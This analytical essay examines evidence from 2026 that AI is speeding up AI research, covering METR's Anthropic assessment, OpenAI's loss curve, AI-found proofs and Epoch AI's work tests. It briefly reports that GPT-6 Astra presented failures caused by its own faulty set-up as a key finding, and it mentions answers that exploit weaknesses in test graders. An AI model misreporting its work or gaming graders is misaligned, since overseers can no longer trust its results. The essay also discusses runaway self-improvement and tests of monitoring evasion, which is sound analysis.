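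Based only on released models, one can argue that progress jumped once, with the large model Mythos, and then continued at the old rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks unreleased internal models rule this out, because their scores continue along the steeper line. The forum user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, found that a jump at Mythos also fits those scores quite well if the slope afterwards is 1.63 times the earlier slope. On that reading, progress did accelerate, but part of the year's gain came from the jump.

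### What METR ruled out, and what Anthropic removed

If a company starts enlarging its training runs faster than before, its models will improve faster even without help from AI. METR was confident that this had not happened at Anthropic, which had given it figures for the computing power used in each kind of training. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) summarizes the finding as no speedup in the growth of training compute. Training runs may well have kept growing, but if they grew at the old rate, they contributed no more to each year's progress than they used to, so the extra progress had to come from something else.

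The runs may also have been smaller than outsiders assumed. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. That is under a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, a 2025 model.

Readers can't check the full calculation because Anthropic, which had the right to redact anything not already public, removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The redacted material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it was protecting information "that could accelerate other AI developers". McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. The evaluators wrote that the public had to rely on their judgment more than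 would be ideal.

The missing details about bottlenecks are especially important for the hardware argument. Mowshowitz reports that the team saw no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would stop progress from speeding up further, and Davidson says this conclusion covers the next twelve months. A full analysis might have shown how closely research speed follows the supply of computing power for experiments, a relationship that economists had been trying to infer from wages and chip prices.

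### How much of the speed-up came from AI?

METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026. If that guess and the factor of 1.9 are both right, AI added about 0.72 times the old pace, and Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times the old pace without AI's contribution. The team called the 80 percent figure substantially uncertain and thought other causes had played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025.

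The interviews support a large contribution from AI, but not unanimously. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which the evaluators treated as very loose evidence. Someone who prepares an experiment in an afternoon instead of two weeks may still have to wait for the computers to run it.

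So far AI mostly helps people do research. It can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life". This help counts as a self-improvement loop in Hubinger's broad sense, but AI is not yet designing its own successor.

In a comment on the assessment, added to his running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist proposed a rival explanation, that Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company started using rewards to train them to reason step by step. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their rate of improvement rose by a very similar amount. If AI assistance had caused a second acceleration on top of the first, he argued,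 the best models in the industry should now be improving four times as fast as before 2024. Instead, each company's rate of improvement had roughly doubled once.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), an analysis of earlier data, makes this explanation more plausible. It fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of ability and tested how well each curve predicted later scores. Progress had sped up on three of the measures. A pair of straight lines fitted these best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, and the line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. The fourth measure, which allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, although there was only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

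Reasoning training would make Anthropic's line steeper once and then leave it straight, as happened with OpenAI's. If better models are helping researchers build still better models faster, the line should keep getting steeper. A year of scores from a few internal models is too little data to tell a straight line from a gentle curve. The evaluators had other evidence for their 80 percent figure, but Anthropic redacted it.

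### Computing power for research

METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for *training*. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, pointed to the computing power that researchers use for experiments. If AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, and their employer has a strong reason to buy them more computing power. He used a formula from Greenblatt:

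rate of software progress = constant × (labour)⁰·⁵⁵ × (research computing power)⁰·⁴⁵

If AI doubles the effective amount of labour and the company also doubles its research computing power, progress doubles. The extra labour alone would have raised progress by only 46 percent, so on a logarithmic scale it accounts for 55 percent of the increase. If METR's 80 percent includes the effects of both, AI's own share is 0.8 × 0.55, or 44 percent. Tadepalli also concludes that counting the additional computing power brings AI's share below half.

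His case starts from what Anthropic had an incentive to do, so its strength depends on whether the company really expanded its research computing power that much. One could also object that AI deserves credit for the purchase, since Anthropic would have had less use for the extra machines without it. That is a fair point about what caused the acceleration, but it doesn't help much in judging whether the loop could run on a fixed stock of chips, because then nobody could buy more.

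Davidson divides the loop into three stages: better models supply more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. He now thinks the first stage is much stronger, because about two years' worth of progress on the index produced far more labour than he expected. He changed his mind only slightly about the second, where computing power is the bottleneck. A twofold speed-up is evidence against the extreme view that extra labour barely helps, but it barely tests the more moderate view that limited computing power will stop the speed-up at several times today's pace, because Anthropic had not reached any such ceiling.

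### OpenAI's loss record

On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the log-perplexity, or pretraining loss, of 13 models the company had trained since GPT-3.5. OpenAI had tested each model, before any training by reward, on how well it predicted the same held-out portion of the company's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures, leaving out OpenAI's internal model, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR. From 2022 until February 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year, and after that by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast.

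The models in the middle of this period had a loss of about 0.90. If OpenAI uses the same units as the scaling laws, these models typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 41 percent. A year of progress at the old rate would raise this to 42 percent, and a year at the new rate would raise it to 48 percent.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that there was little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. The loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3 and had dropped substantially by GPT-6.2. Scaling laws predict the opposite pattern, because progress should slow if a company steadily enlarges its models without changing its methods.

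There are at least four possible explanations:

- The break may be partly an artefact. Ord raised this concern, and OpenAI admits that it used only a small amount of held-out code. The company also changed the way it divides text into tokens with GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so unless OpenAI corrected for this, the change may have hidden some of the progress made before 2026. It can't explain the rapid fall since February.
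- OpenAI may have released a backlog. The forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, recalls that its president, Greg Brockman, described a model of about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI had also failed to enlarge its pretraining runs for two years, so it had spare computing power to use once it solved the problem.
- The training text may have improved. If newer models learn from more code like OpenAI's own, they will predict that code better, even if they have improved less at predicting other text.
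- AI may have helped researchers find better training methods.

The backlog explanation greatly lowers the estimated speedup. gw estimates that GPT-6.2 followed the March model by five or six months. If the total fall in loss since early 2024 is spread evenly over the whole period, the rate is about 0.05 a year, which is somewhat more than twice the old rate instead of seven times. The explanation also requires no contribution from AI, which is why gw calls it "the null hypothesis to beat". Pachocki seems to expect AI's main effect to come later. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that he thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries.

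OpenAI could separate these explanations by publishing more. The computing power used in each run would show how much of the fall came from bigger runs. Training one small model with the methods of 2024 and another with those of 2026, using the same computing power and text, would isolate the effect of the methods. Measuring the loss on novels or news articles would show whether the gain is limited to code. A list of the main innovations, with the date of each and who or what proposed it, would be the best evidence of how much AI contributed.

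### Loss and ability

It is tempting to read a sevenfold change in loss as a sevenfold change in progress, but the two have often moved separately. Jared Kaplan, whose team reported the scaling law of 2020, is now Anthropic's chief science officer. On 4 December he published his company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's capability index. Faisal gives the figures:

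| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on the index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models predict text about equally well, but o3 is far more capable than GPT-4o because of its later training by reward. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores lower than o1. Similarly, the scores of three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet rise from 130 to 140 at nearly the same loss.

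The reverse happened in 2026, when OpenAI's loss broke sharply from its trend and the general indexes of ability did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that three METR researchers suggested a reason on 5 December. Models may differ in how well they use many output tokens, for example when they work through a problem at length before answering, and loss does not measure this ability. The researchers called this a hypothesis and said it had been reviewed less than their usual reports.

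The long flat stretch is as interesting for the hardware argument as the fall. Between 2023 and 2025, OpenAI made little progress on the quantity that scaling laws predict, but its models still became much more capable because researchers had found a different way to use computing power.

### Google DeepMind's steady line

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had found no significant speed-up in its progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and greater investment in the organisation.

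A month later, by contrast, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called recursive self-improvement, in the broad sense, a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reported his comments from a 29 November interview.

He and the October report may both be right, since AI can contribute a lot to progress without making it faster. As ideas get harder to find, a company has to keep increasing its effort to hold a steady pace. Companies used to do so by hiring people and buying chips. If AI now supplies much of the increase, it is a major factor in every gain even though the index still rises in a straight line. The company's models may also have improved between the report and the interview.

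Anthropic and DeepMind both had AI writing much of their code, but only Anthropic reported that its pace had doubled. Anthropic may have used AI much better, or something other than AI-written code may explain a good part of the difference. The gap may also be smaller than it looks, because the companies measure ability with different indexes.

### Cotra's extrapolation

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra drew on METR's assessment to argue that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. She now works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

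She began by working out how much faster Anthropic's researchers must have become. If the growth of training runs hasn't changed, methods must improve *more* than twice as fast for effective compute to grow twice as fast. With *f* as the share of earlier progress that came from methods, the required speed-up is:

(1 + f) ÷ f

This figure is 3 if methods previously supplied half of all progress, and 2.5 if they supplied two-thirds. Cotra used a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about AI's contribution.

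Cotra assumed that labour and experiments matter equally in finding better methods, and that computing power for experiments did not grow any faster. The rate of discovery then rises with the square root of labour, so a speed-up of 2 to 3 times requires 4 to 9 times as much labour. She raised this to about 10 times because faster progress uses up the easy discoveries faster. She noted that this estimate was surprisingly close to the factor of 12 in the Slack polls.

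The result depends heavily on how much experiments matter. If computing power has two-thirds of the weight, as in one of the corrections to *r* that Ho and Whitfill considered, labour must increase by the cube of the speedup, or 8 to 27 times. If Anthropic expanded its research computing power in step with AI labour, as Tadepalli suspects, each would need to increase only 2 to 3 times, and the agreement with the polls would be a coincidence.

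From there Cotra expects the gains to compound. A toy calculation, simpler than her model, shows how much the timing depends on what each further doubling of speed requires. The calculation assumes that Anthropic now works at twice its old pace, and a "year of progress" means what it achieved in a year at the old pace.

| Years of progress needed for successive doublings of pace | Time each takes | Result |
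|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 ... | 6, 3, 1.5 months ... | Infinite speed after 12 months |
| 2, 2, 2 ... | 12, 6, 3 months ... | Infinite speed after 24 months |
| 1, 2, 4 ... | 6, 6, 6 months ... | Pace doubles every 6 months |
| 1, 3, 9 ... | 6, 9, 13.5 months ... | Each doubling takes longer |

This is Yudkowsky's 1996 series with a measured starting point. Anthropic's pace doubled once, during a year that produced roughly two years' worth of progress. That fits the second row better than the first, but we can't tell from a single doubling whether the next will require the same amount of progress or three times as much. Part of the doubling may also have had causes other than AI.

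Cotra calls her extrapolation naive, and it is mainly useful for showing how close runaway self-improvement might be if nothing gets in the way. It deserves some weight because the acceleration surprised well-informed people. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. Davidson accepts that full automation of AI research is closer than he had thought, but he still considers an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable" and finds it plausible that a shortage of computing power for experiments will slow progress later.

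### The case for fading returns

Naam had argued in 2014 that minds get harder to design as they become more intelligent. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), he agreed that AI was already helping to improve itself, but estimated that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger even to sustain itself. He argued that impressive gains on tests bring sharply diminishing returns in real research, that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources, and that companies may need better AI just to avoid slowing down.

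Naam's estimate can be expressed as *k* from Fermi's chain reaction, which here is the number of new improvements that each improvement leads to. If a self-sustaining loop has a *k* of 1, the current value is between 0.1 and 0.2 by Naam's figures. At the upper value, one improvement leads to 0.2 of another, which leads to 0.04 of another, and so on. Counting the first improvement, the total is 1 ÷ (1 − *k*), so the loop adds between 11 and 25 percent to progress from other sources.

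Naam wrote before METR and OpenAI published their figures, when he could still say there were no signs of acceleration. If Anthropic's pace was 1.9 times the old one and AI contributed 0.72 times the old pace, AI was responsible for about 38 percent of its progress. This suggests a *k* of nearly 0.4, and the loop would need to become about 2.6 times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues had found a smaller gap, with a gain of 9 percent per index point when a self-sustaining loop needed 15 percent. These estimates come from different models, so the comparison is rough. All three put the loop below the threshold, but Naam's puts it much further below.

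His point about resources is stronger. It explains DeepMind's steady line, and it implies that a measured speed-up could fade as soon as the supply of AI labour stops growing quickly. He also admitted that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI and that he might be underestimating it too.

Nathan Lambert, who writes about training language models, accepted in March 2026 that AI would become central to AI research. But he argued in *Lossy self-improvement* (2026) that runaway self-improvement also requires that models keep producing better models, that each round bring a bigger improvement than the last, and that friction not build up along the way. He expected friction to undermine all three conditions, so that progress would be closer to linear than exponential.

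One source of friction is that the research AI can automate is too narrow. An agent can run experiments overnight to lower a single number, such as a model's loss, but the best human researchers make many ideas work together and watch many measures at once. Lambert wrote that over 90 percent of the challenge in the later stages of training is gaining the last 1 to 3 percent of performance without damaging the model elsewhere. He also expected more wasted and repeated work as companies put more agents on the same problem. The λ in Ord's equation already allows for such repetition.

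The later evidence counts partly against Lambert's argument. Anthropic's index combines many tests, yet it still began rising faster, because people could combine the ideas while AI did the narrower work. The loop can therefore be useful even while people remain part of it. But the index covers well-specified tasks, and Epoch AI had found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. If Lambert is right, the speed-up should weaken as the remaining tasks get harder to specify and grade.

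His straight line is also less reassuring than it sounds, because the task lengths that METR measures rise in a straight line only on a logarithmic scale, which means they grow exponentially. Steady progress of this kind could make AI capable of most research within a few years, even without an intelligence explosion.

### Choosing to wait

Anthropic's own policy on this loop, according to Cotra, sets a threshold at which AI has made overall progress twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much. The company told investors in the autumn that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning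 threshold.

Pachocki published OpenAI's loss record partly to propose a way to slow AI development. Companies would adopt common limits on loss and other measures, and promise not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan wants to cooperate but objects to a limit on loss alone. Such a limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3, and companies could get around it by using more reinforcement learning to train smaller models. He prefers a capability index, direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is accelerating AI research, with independent auditors working inside the laboratories.

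Lorica also reports that companies could use the waiting time to find better training methods, which is a problem for any rule that delays large training runs but doesn't restrict research. Tadepalli thinks his result favours limits on computing power for research. If more than a third of the recent acceleration came from additional computing power for experiments, such limits would slow the self-improvement loop.

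In late November Anthropic decided to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) by Dario Amodei, its chief executive. No incident forced the decision, and smaller experiments continued. As a trial, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

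The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a median forecast in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by 2 to 3 days, or about one day for every two or three weeks of waiting. Such a small effect is unsurprising when one company delays one training run while its researchers keep working and its competitors change nothing. The forecast is weak evidence that nobody could prevent advanced AI, because it covers only what one company can achieve alone. A pause by several companies that also covered research would remove the main ways of making up the lost time, but it would require agreement and checking that Anthropic's six-week delay did not.

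## 2026: whether AI supplies ideas or only labour

So far AI has sped up AI research mainly by supplying labour, while people have come up with most of the ideas. If progress requires a few rare ideas, there will eventually be nothing useful left for cheap labour to do without them. The best evidence that computing power can also produce new ideas came from mathematics in 2026, but AI did less well on everyday research tasks.

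### A new code and an unlikely polynomial

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture concerns problems with many unknowns, each with a fixed list of possible values, and many rules that each link two unknowns. The rules are "unique" because choosing a value for one unknown leaves exactly one permitted value for the other. If some choice of values obeys every rule, it is easy to find by guessing one value and following the links. According to the conjecture, when no choice obeys every rule and each unknown has enough possible values, no fast method can tell whether some choice obeys 99 percent of the rules or none obeys even 1 percent, unless thousands of other famously hard problems also have fast methods. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) explains that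 such problems can be extremely hard even for someone who would accept a poor approximation.

In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) published the first reactions of his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years. Proofs in this area often rely on a code, a way of writing out an answer with so much repetition that someone can catch a wrong one by checking a few places. Moshkovitz wrote that OpenAI's proof used a "completely new bizarre code", built up from smaller copies of itself, instead of either of two familiar codes. She found the paper impossible to read without AI's help, and thought there might still be a more natural proof. The proof-checking program Lean had verified the result, but apparently no human yet understood it.

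People were still having ideas of this kind. Dor Minzer of MIT had worked on related problems for seven years. According to Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026), he and two doctoral students had used a new code of their own to prove a weaker result. When they heard rumours of OpenAI's proof, they rushed out a 95-page manuscript in three days.

The second result disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which is about polynomial maps. Such a map turns one list of numbers into another of the same length by adding and multiplying. If it stretches or shrinks volume by the same nonzero factor everywhere, it never flattens anything, so two different inputs that are close enough together always have different outputs. The conjecture was that *no* two inputs could share an output, however far apart they were.

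In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced a map in three variables that meets the condition but sends three inputs to the same output. The inputs (0, 0, −0.25), (1, −1.5, 6.5) and (−1, 1.5, 6.5) all produce (−0.25, 0, 0).

Other people had verified the counterexample by the next morning, according to Fortune (2026). Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked it independently by computer in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. They note that the announcement credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Anthropic's model Claude Fable with work leading to the map.

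The mathematician Terence Tao explained in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) why brute force was very unlikely to find such a map. A general polynomial of the same degree has 120 coefficients, so a map made of three has 360. These coefficients must satisfy about 1,300 equations at once to keep the volume factor constant. Even if every coefficient had to be −1, 0 or 1, there would be about 10¹⁷² maps to try, far more than the 10¹²⁰ operations the whole universe could perform under Lloyd's limit.

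The map comes from splitting a polynomial with three different factors into one factor and the product of the other two. There are three ways to do this, which is why three inputs can share an output. Surprisingly, a suitable collection of these splittings has the same structure as ordinary three-dimensional space, and Tao had no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for that. This account shows that there was an idea to find, but people worked it out afterwards, so it does not show how Fable found the map.

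A third example is OpenAI's May 2026 disproof of Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), the disproof used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics, and people substantially improved it within weeks. Aaronson's *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance* describes another case, in which people did almost all the work of building a new counterexample but were inspired by the model's counterexample. This is good evidence of insight, because a lucky answer would not usually help anyone solve a different problem.

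### How many attempts?

These results would be easier to judge if we knew how many attempts they took and how much computing power OpenAI and Anthropic used. Neither figure seems to be public for the Unique Games proof or the Jacobian counterexample. There is a little evidence about failures. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that, after OpenAI's model Astra solved the ten problems in August, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said it had also tried other major problems without success.

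In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts. They came from an unreleased internal model and were at different stages of verification, according to the catalogue *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026). The next day OpenAI withdrew three because of sign errors and patched 14 others, Huxiu reports. So AI was producing mathematics in bulk, but we can't calculate its success rate without knowing how many problems it failed to solve.

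If one attempt in 10,000 produces a correct proof and each attempt costs $100, a company should expect to pay about $1 million for a proof. Lean can identify the correct attempt. A mathematician who reads only that proof may see a brilliant idea, though the company got it by paying for enough attempts. The proof counts as perspiration under the rough test that perspiration is whatever a bigger budget would reliably deliver sooner.

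Whether we call this insight makes little difference to the hardware argument. Legg had argued that more computing power lets researchers search more programs, but a blind search of possible proofs would be hopeless. A trained model makes far better guesses, so a feasible number of attempts may be enough, provided that something can recognise a correct one.

### When nobody can check the answer

Now suppose that the 10,000 attempts are proposals for AI research, that only one is good, and that no program can verify which. An expert judge always accepts the good proposal but also accepts 1 percent of the bad ones, so about 100 bad proposals get through with it. If the only reliable test is a large training run, finding the good one could take a hundred runs. A proof checker avoids this problem because it almost never accepts a wrong proof.

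Mathematicians had also chosen the problems. Khot proposed his conjecture 24 years before OpenAI proved it, and generations had already decided that the Jacobian conjecture mattered. Somebody choosing a direction for AI research must guess which unanswered question is worth months of work, and may never learn whether another would have been better. Moshkovitz imagined a "heavenly" future in mathematics for people with vision and creative ideas, where AI could help check and carry out those ideas.

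AI research falls somewhere between the two. Researchers can catch some bad ideas by checking a model's loss, but small tests can mislead them and loss is an imperfect guide to ability. The AI researchers interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) thought engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas. The mathematical results suggest that division is too simple, because AI can now produce striking ideas when there is a reliable way to test them.

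### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI tested AI on work that no program could reliably grade. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks based on its employees' work (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres and the design of research projects. Each model got its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

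In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements that Epoch AI would apply to a person's work. The paper warns that this doesn't mean AI was 65 percent of the way to automating the jobs, because the models may have met the easier requirements. For example, the models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments someone could run.

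One mistake shows why such work is hard to grade. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low for the models it was testing, so 22 percent of the runs returned nothing. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. An automatic check might well have passed the result, because the program had run and the numbers were real. Someone had to notice that the faulty set-up had caused the failures.

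*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), published by Epoch AI on 17 November, found that none of six newer models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 82 percent, though they score about the same on Epoch AI's benchmark index. Two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings.

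The models also preferred their own output to better work by people. This matters because the simplest way to use more computing power is to run a task many times and keep the best answer. If the model choosing the answer picks the wrong one, a thousand attempts may be little better than ten. A human judge would solve this problem but would have to read a thousand reports.

The contrast with mathematics is not entirely fair, because Epoch AI gave each model one attempt, whereas OpenAI may have made thousands and published the successes. The test was also small and relied on one organisation's judgment. But employees don't usually get a thousand attempts either, and the models could have revised their work before submitting it.

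These limits may not last. Hong and colleagues had to remove a basic chart-making task from the October test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. If the October and November scores are comparable, the leading score rose 17 points in under a month. A few more gains of that size would change the result, unless the remaining requirements are the ones that depend most on judgment.

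### Improving a component by trial and scoring

AI research also includes many smaller problems with a clear score, such as making a piece of code run faster. In May 2025 Google DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve, a system that works on such problems in repeated rounds:

1. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes another program to score the results.
2. AlphaEvolve selects some of the better versions found so far and gives them to a language model.
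3. The language model proposes changes to the code.
4. The scoring program runs each new version and measures how well it does.
5. AlphaEvolve stores the promising versions and starts another round.

Older forms of artificial evolution changed programs more or less at random. A language model has learned from a huge amount of code, so many more of its changes make sense. AlphaEvolve still needs the scoring program, because the model's changes are often wrong.

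DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve found a better rule for assigning work to machines, which recovered an average of 0.7 percent of Google's worldwide computing power. It also made an important calculation in the training of Google's Gemini models 23 percent faster, which cut total training time by 1 percent. AlphaEvolve used Gemini models, so this was a small feedback loop. It also reduced the time needed to optimise such code from months of engineers' work to days.

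The two figures for Gemini fit Amdahl's law. A calculation that runs 23 percent faster takes about 19 percent less time. If that cut total training time by 1 percent, the calculation must have accounted for only about a twentieth of the total. Halving the training time would take 69 successive savings of 1 percent. Such gains are worth a lot of money to a large company, but they will not produce an intelligence explosion unless AI can find a great many of them.

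AlphaEvolve also found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best general method, which Volker Strassen published in 1969, needed 49. For larger grids, doubling the width multiplies the work by 7 with Strassen's method and by about 6.93 with the new one. Aaronson lists an October 2026 proof by OpenAI's mathematics model that the work need grow only about 4.8-fold with each doubling, compared with about 5.2-fold for the best earlier theoretical methods. He says the proof takes a completely different approach.

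The bigger idea isn't necessarily more useful for building AI. The earlier theoretical methods are too cumbersome for real computers, and making the work grow more slowly with input size doesn't by itself fix that. Another October result beat a barrier that had stood since the 1960s for the Fourier transform, a standard tool for analysing signals. The improvement would be less than a trillionth on any input a computer could hold, going by the formula Aaronson gives. AlphaEvolve's modest change to Gemini's code, by contrast, saved time immediately.

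In 2026 DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus settled nine more of Erdős's problems and wrote its proofs in Lean, Aaronson reports. People had again supplied the problems, and a program could check the answers. METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) allowed people eight hours of active work to speed up a script for giving a model further training. They were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 to help them. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, making them about 1.8 times as fast.

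In this kind of work, people still choose the component, decide how to score it and judge whether the gain matters. The score has to cover everything they care about. If it rewards only speed, the search may find a fast program that gives slightly wrong answers, and the people running it may not notice until they train a large model.

### Reed's objection and the best reply

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) argues that the whole self-improvement loop could go wrong because of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. He expects AI systems that improve themselves in an isolated data centre to get better and better test scores without gaining the same ability in the outside world.

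Reed starts from the view that AI gets good at what it can practise. Companies have plenty of material for programming, because code is both the record of the work and the work itself. For most other jobs they have only descriptions. Reed compares this to training AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess and Go program, on commentary about chess instead of on games. He argues that learning more from each example wouldn't help if there are no examples of the right kind.

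Simulating the missing practice wouldn't solve the problem either, because AI researchers inside a data centre could not tell whether a simulation was accurate without comparing it with the real activity. Some of the information doesn't exist yet, such as how customers will react to a product that nobody has offered them. Reed concludes that general superintelligence will require slow and expensive use of AI throughout the economy.

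His best evidence is about a programming test called SWE-bench. The people who maintain the software would have rejected almost half of the submissions that automatic graders accepted. Suppose a model passes 40 of 100 tasks and the maintainers would accept 20 of its answers. If a later version passes 80, its score has doubled, but the number of useful answers could be anywhere from 20, if all the additional ones exploit weaknesses in the grading, to 60, if they are all good.

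If Reed is right, premise 3 has a problem that faster chips can't fix, because some of the necessary trials depend on how fast events happen outside the computer. But AI research consists largely of programming and running experiments on computers, so his argument leaves open that the loop could make AI much better at AI research. He doubts that this ability will carry over to curing Alzheimer's disease or running a large company.

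*Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (2025) suggests that progress is also uneven because companies trying to win the AI race concentrate on automating AI research, and don't prioritise other abilities until that work stops producing gains. Some of AI's weaknesses may therefore persist because few people have tried hard to fix them. This weakens Reed's inference from current models, but it doesn't provide the missing data.

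The best reply is that automated researchers might not need examples of every job. They could look for better ways to learn an unfamiliar task, as people do in a new job, and test those methods on tasks kept out of the training data. Reed answers that they could not judge a general learning method without a varied set of real problems. They already have many such problems, including new games, open mathematical questions and unfamiliar software, but it isn't clear how much variety they would need.

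The evidence from games is mixed. According to Mantell and Stewart, the best models went within six months from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90 percent of runs at its basic difficulty. But the game is nearly ten years old, so their training data could have included a lot about it. GPT-6 Astra won 35 percent of runs at the hardest difficulty of the sequel, released in 2026, while top human players win about 95 percent. So some ability carries over to a newer game, though the sequel resembles the original.

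Learning from experience is a harder test, and the reply to Reed depends on it. Epoch AI had models play the complex board game Earthborne Rangers repeatedly to see whether they would learn from their mistakes, and *The Epoch Brief* for July 2026 reported little evidence that they did. If later models improve with each attempt at a game that is new to them, it will be much harder to argue that they need separate data for every job.

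Even Reed thinks superintelligence is possible and doubts that the world will look remotely normal in fifty years. Companies can also collect the data he describes while they automate their research, so the loop can draw on outside information. But they would need cooperation from hospitals, factories and other organisations with records of real work. Reed thinks these organisations have far more power over AI development than they realise, since they could refuse to share their data or set conditions for its use. AI companies could get around a refusal by building factories and hiring workers, but this would be slow, expensive and much harder to hide than an experiment in a data centre.
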